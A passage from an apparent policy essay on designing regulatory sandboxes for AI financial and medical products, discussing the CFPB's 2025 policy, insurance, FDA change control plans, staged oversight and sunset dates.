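A regulator can also leave private claims in force, as a no-action letter does. This requires nothing of the agency and still protects customers if a new director loses interest in the programme. But the company remains exposed to lawsuits over unclear law, which may be the reason it wanted an assurance. As a compromise, the regulator or legislature could keep claims for actual losses and suspend the fixed sums that some statutes award without proof of loss, much as the SANDBOX Act would. Upstart's change to its use of education data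 is limited evidence for keeping claims.

A promise to pay or the threat of a lawsuit does not restrain a company that lacks the money. In the example, a start-up with $3 million takes no care, whatever the law says. Insurance or a bond would address this problem, but the CFPB's 2025 policy required neither. With a bond, a company deposits money with a third party before the test, victims are paid from it, and the company gets back whatever remains. This makes the money available but excludes careful start-ups that cannot raise it.

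Insurance spreads the cost, but it can bring moral hazard back. If the insurer charges the same premium regardless of how the company behaves, the company saves nothing by taking care. The insurer therefore has to inspect the company and base the premium on what it finds. In the example, moving from basic to full care costs $0.30 million and cuts the insurer's expected payout by $0.36 million, which is 3 per cent of $12 million. A discount between those two figures leaves both sides better off. An insurer can't offer that discount if it can't tell basic care from full care, and insurers have few past losses from which to price a new kind of AI system.

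The economist Judson Boomhower found encouraging evidence in a 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas. After an insurance requirement made it harder for companies to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy, small producers' environmental record improved, and they produced less. However, oil wells are much easier to insure than AI systems, and no ordinary policy would cover an accident as large as the $500 billion one imagined for a frontier model.

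### Approving a range of changes

Automatic rescission, the CFPB's eighth condition, works even if the regulator is slow, because no official has to notice a change to the product or make a decision. But the company has to judge whether each update is material. If it wrongly decides that one is not, it may operate for months without the protection it thinks it has.

What an approval covers for an AI model depends largely on how the application describes the product. If the description fixes every variable and setting, the next retraining ends the approval. If it mentions only a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of default, the company could add applicants' universities to the model and argue that nothing material had changed. The CFPB would consider requests to modify an approval, but the policy mentioned public comment only for the original application.

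The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for AI-enabled medical devices that avoids both extremes. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

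Ropes & Gray (2024) considered such plans particularly useful for devices that are meant to evolve. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the FDA first drafted the guidance for machine learning alone, but that the final version covers all AI-enabled software functions in medical devices.

A financial regulator could adapt the idea for an AI lender. An approved range might look like this:

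| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| **Retraining on new repayment records with the same variables** | Run the agreed tests, keep the results and release the version if it passes |
| **Adding a variable from a list the regulator has approved** | Run the same tests and notify the regulator before release |
| **New kinds of data, new types of borrower or larger loans** | Apply for a modification; the approval does not cover the change until the regulator agrees |
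| **A version that fails a test after release** | Return to the previous version and report the failure |

The tests should compare each version with the one that the regulator originally examined. If the approved model has an adverse impact ratio of 0.92 for Black applicants, and each monthly version may be up to 0.01 worse than the last, every version could pass and the ratio could still fall to 0.80 within a year. The regulator should also hold back some of the test data, or a company could keep trying versions until one passed by luck.

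The main drawback is the work of agreeing on the tests. Upstart and its monitor failed to agree, but Upstart could reject the monitor's rule without losing anything. A company that wants an approval has a reason to reach agreement. The method suits a narrow product, such as a lending model, better than a general-purpose model, because the developer of a general-purpose model may not be able to list its new abilities in advance.

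### Loosening oversight as results come in

A regulator has to set the terms at the beginning, when it knows least about the product. Staged oversight lets it start with strict terms and relax them as evidence builds up, as Utah is doing with acne prescriptions. Each stage should end after enough successful cases, however long that takes.

The regulator can calculate how many cases a test needs. If a product makes a serious mistake with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 100 cases without a mistake, the regulator can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500, the limit is 0.6 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 cases without a mistake.

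This reasoning holds only if later cases resemble earlier ones. The count should restart when the product moves from acne creams to heart drugs, or when the model has a major update, although the company could shorten the wait after an update by first running the new version on old cases. After a serious mistake, the regulator should return the product to an earlier stage. For a frontier model in a closed test, the stages could limit what the model can access, starting with an isolated computer and later adding selected outside services.

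Staged oversight also lets the regulator keep a company from moving to the next stage, which is a milder sanction than withdrawal. The company keeps everything it already had, so it would have a weaker case in court than PredictIt's traders did. It still has a reason to behave well, because it wants to grow.

Staged oversight takes the most work at the start, when skilled people have to check every decision. These reviewers may also become less attentive, since the MHRA found that users may gradually check an accurate system less. Supervisors can test for this by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Support for staged oversight comes mainly from theory, such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument for a limit on growth that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Nobody appears to have compared staged tests with tests on fixed terms.

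### Monitors and published incidents

An independent monitor can examine a system in more depth than a busy agency. But Upstart's monitor could not settle its final dispute with the company, because the arrangement was voluntary. A regulator could make a monitor a condition of approval and decide any disagreement itself. It should also choose the monitor and pay it from a fee charged to the company, so that the company cannot shop for a lenient one. A start-up might be unable to afford years of lawyers and statisticians, so the regulator could reserve monitors for products with many users.

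Under the 2025 policy, the CFPB would have published applications, approvals, refusals and the reasons for them, and decisions to end an approval. It did not promise to publish reports of harm during a test, and it expected to treat much of what companies submitted as confidential. An injury could therefore have stayed secret if it did not lead the agency to end the approval.

Publishing serious incidents helps victims find out who harmed them and helps other developers avoid the same mistake. It also gives companies a reason to report late or not at all, so a company that hides an incident should lose its relief. Public complaints are a partial check on what companies report. That check is weakening in US consumer finance because the CFPB will stop publishing consumers' own accounts in its complaint database, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

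### A date for a rule or an end

The two-year limit in the 2025 policy would have forced the CFPB to reconsider each approval. Husch Blackwell objected that two years might be too short to develop even a basic product. A regulator could meet this objection by starting the two-year period when the first customer uses the product.

A company could apply for an extension at least 90 days before its approval expired. The CFPB would look mainly at whether the data showed benefits to consumers without unexpected harm. It planned to allow longer extensions while it considered changing the underlying rule, and to look for ways to help other companies with similar products in the meantime. If it dropped the rule change, it would end the extension early.

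However, the agency never had to decide whether the rule should change. A stronger condition would set a date by which the agency must either propose a rule open to every company or let the approval lapse. SEC staff set no such date for the Ford relief, which appears to have lasted sixteen years. Rule 144, which replaced most letters on resales, is a better precedent.

A fixed end date could also make a good product lose its approval because officials were slow to write the rule. The regulator could allow one further extension if it has already published a proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also write such programmes into law so that they change less with each administration.

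### Do strict terms leave a programme empty?

Many people in the industry expected nobody to use the 2025 policy. Husch Blackwell called its conditions "nonstarters" and would not encourage clients to apply. On 31 March 2025 the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee told the CFPB that companies were unlikely to take part on these terms. They asked the agency to withdraw both policies and develop "durable programs that transcend administrations".

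The earlier programmes give this objection some support. The CFPB's cautious 2016 policy produced one letter in almost three years. Under its looser 2019 policies, it granted ten letters or similar orders, according to the Congressional Research Service. Easier terms attracted more companies, but the CFPB had trouble finding applicants in both periods.

It is unclear whether anyone applied during the four months of the 2025 policy. The CFPB's *Granted applications*, as it stood in September 2025, names nine organisations and shows no sign of a grant under that policy. The list omits pending and refused applications, so a company may have applied without appearing on it.

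Those four months are a poor test of the terms. If a company had applied on the first day, 10 January, the public could have commented until 11 March, but the agency had largely stopped work about a month earlier. Russell Vought became acting director on 7 February and reportedly told staff to end all supervision and all contact with outside parties (Holland & Knight, 2025). His email went out on a Saturday night, according to CBS News' *Russ Vought orders Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop work*, so companies had about four working weeks to approach a functioning agency. They also had little reason to hurry, since National Mortgage News had reported as soon as the policies appeared that the new administration would probably rescind them.

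The objection is stronger against some conditions than others. A company has to pay lawyers to interpret an "untapped" need whether its product is safe or dangerous. In the earlier example, a flat cost of $50,000 kept the safer company out and let the more dangerous one in. A duty to compensate instead costs companies more if their products are more dangerous. If companies must repay all $12 million of harm, the developer of the AI adviser expects to pay $1.2 million if it takes no care and $120,000 if it takes full care. The company whose product is twenty times safer expects to pay only $60,000.

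A regulator that wants more applicants should therefore first relax the conditions that burden careful and careless companies alike. On the CFPB's list, these are the vague test of need and the ban on former lawyers. The regulator could also admit companies that are only under investigation. It should relax the duties to report, compensate and insure last, because they deter the most dangerous applicants most.

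The CFPB called its withdrawal of the policies in May 2025 "not necessarily final", according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. In November 2026, however, the CFPB invited applications under only one innovation policy, its programme for trial disclosures.
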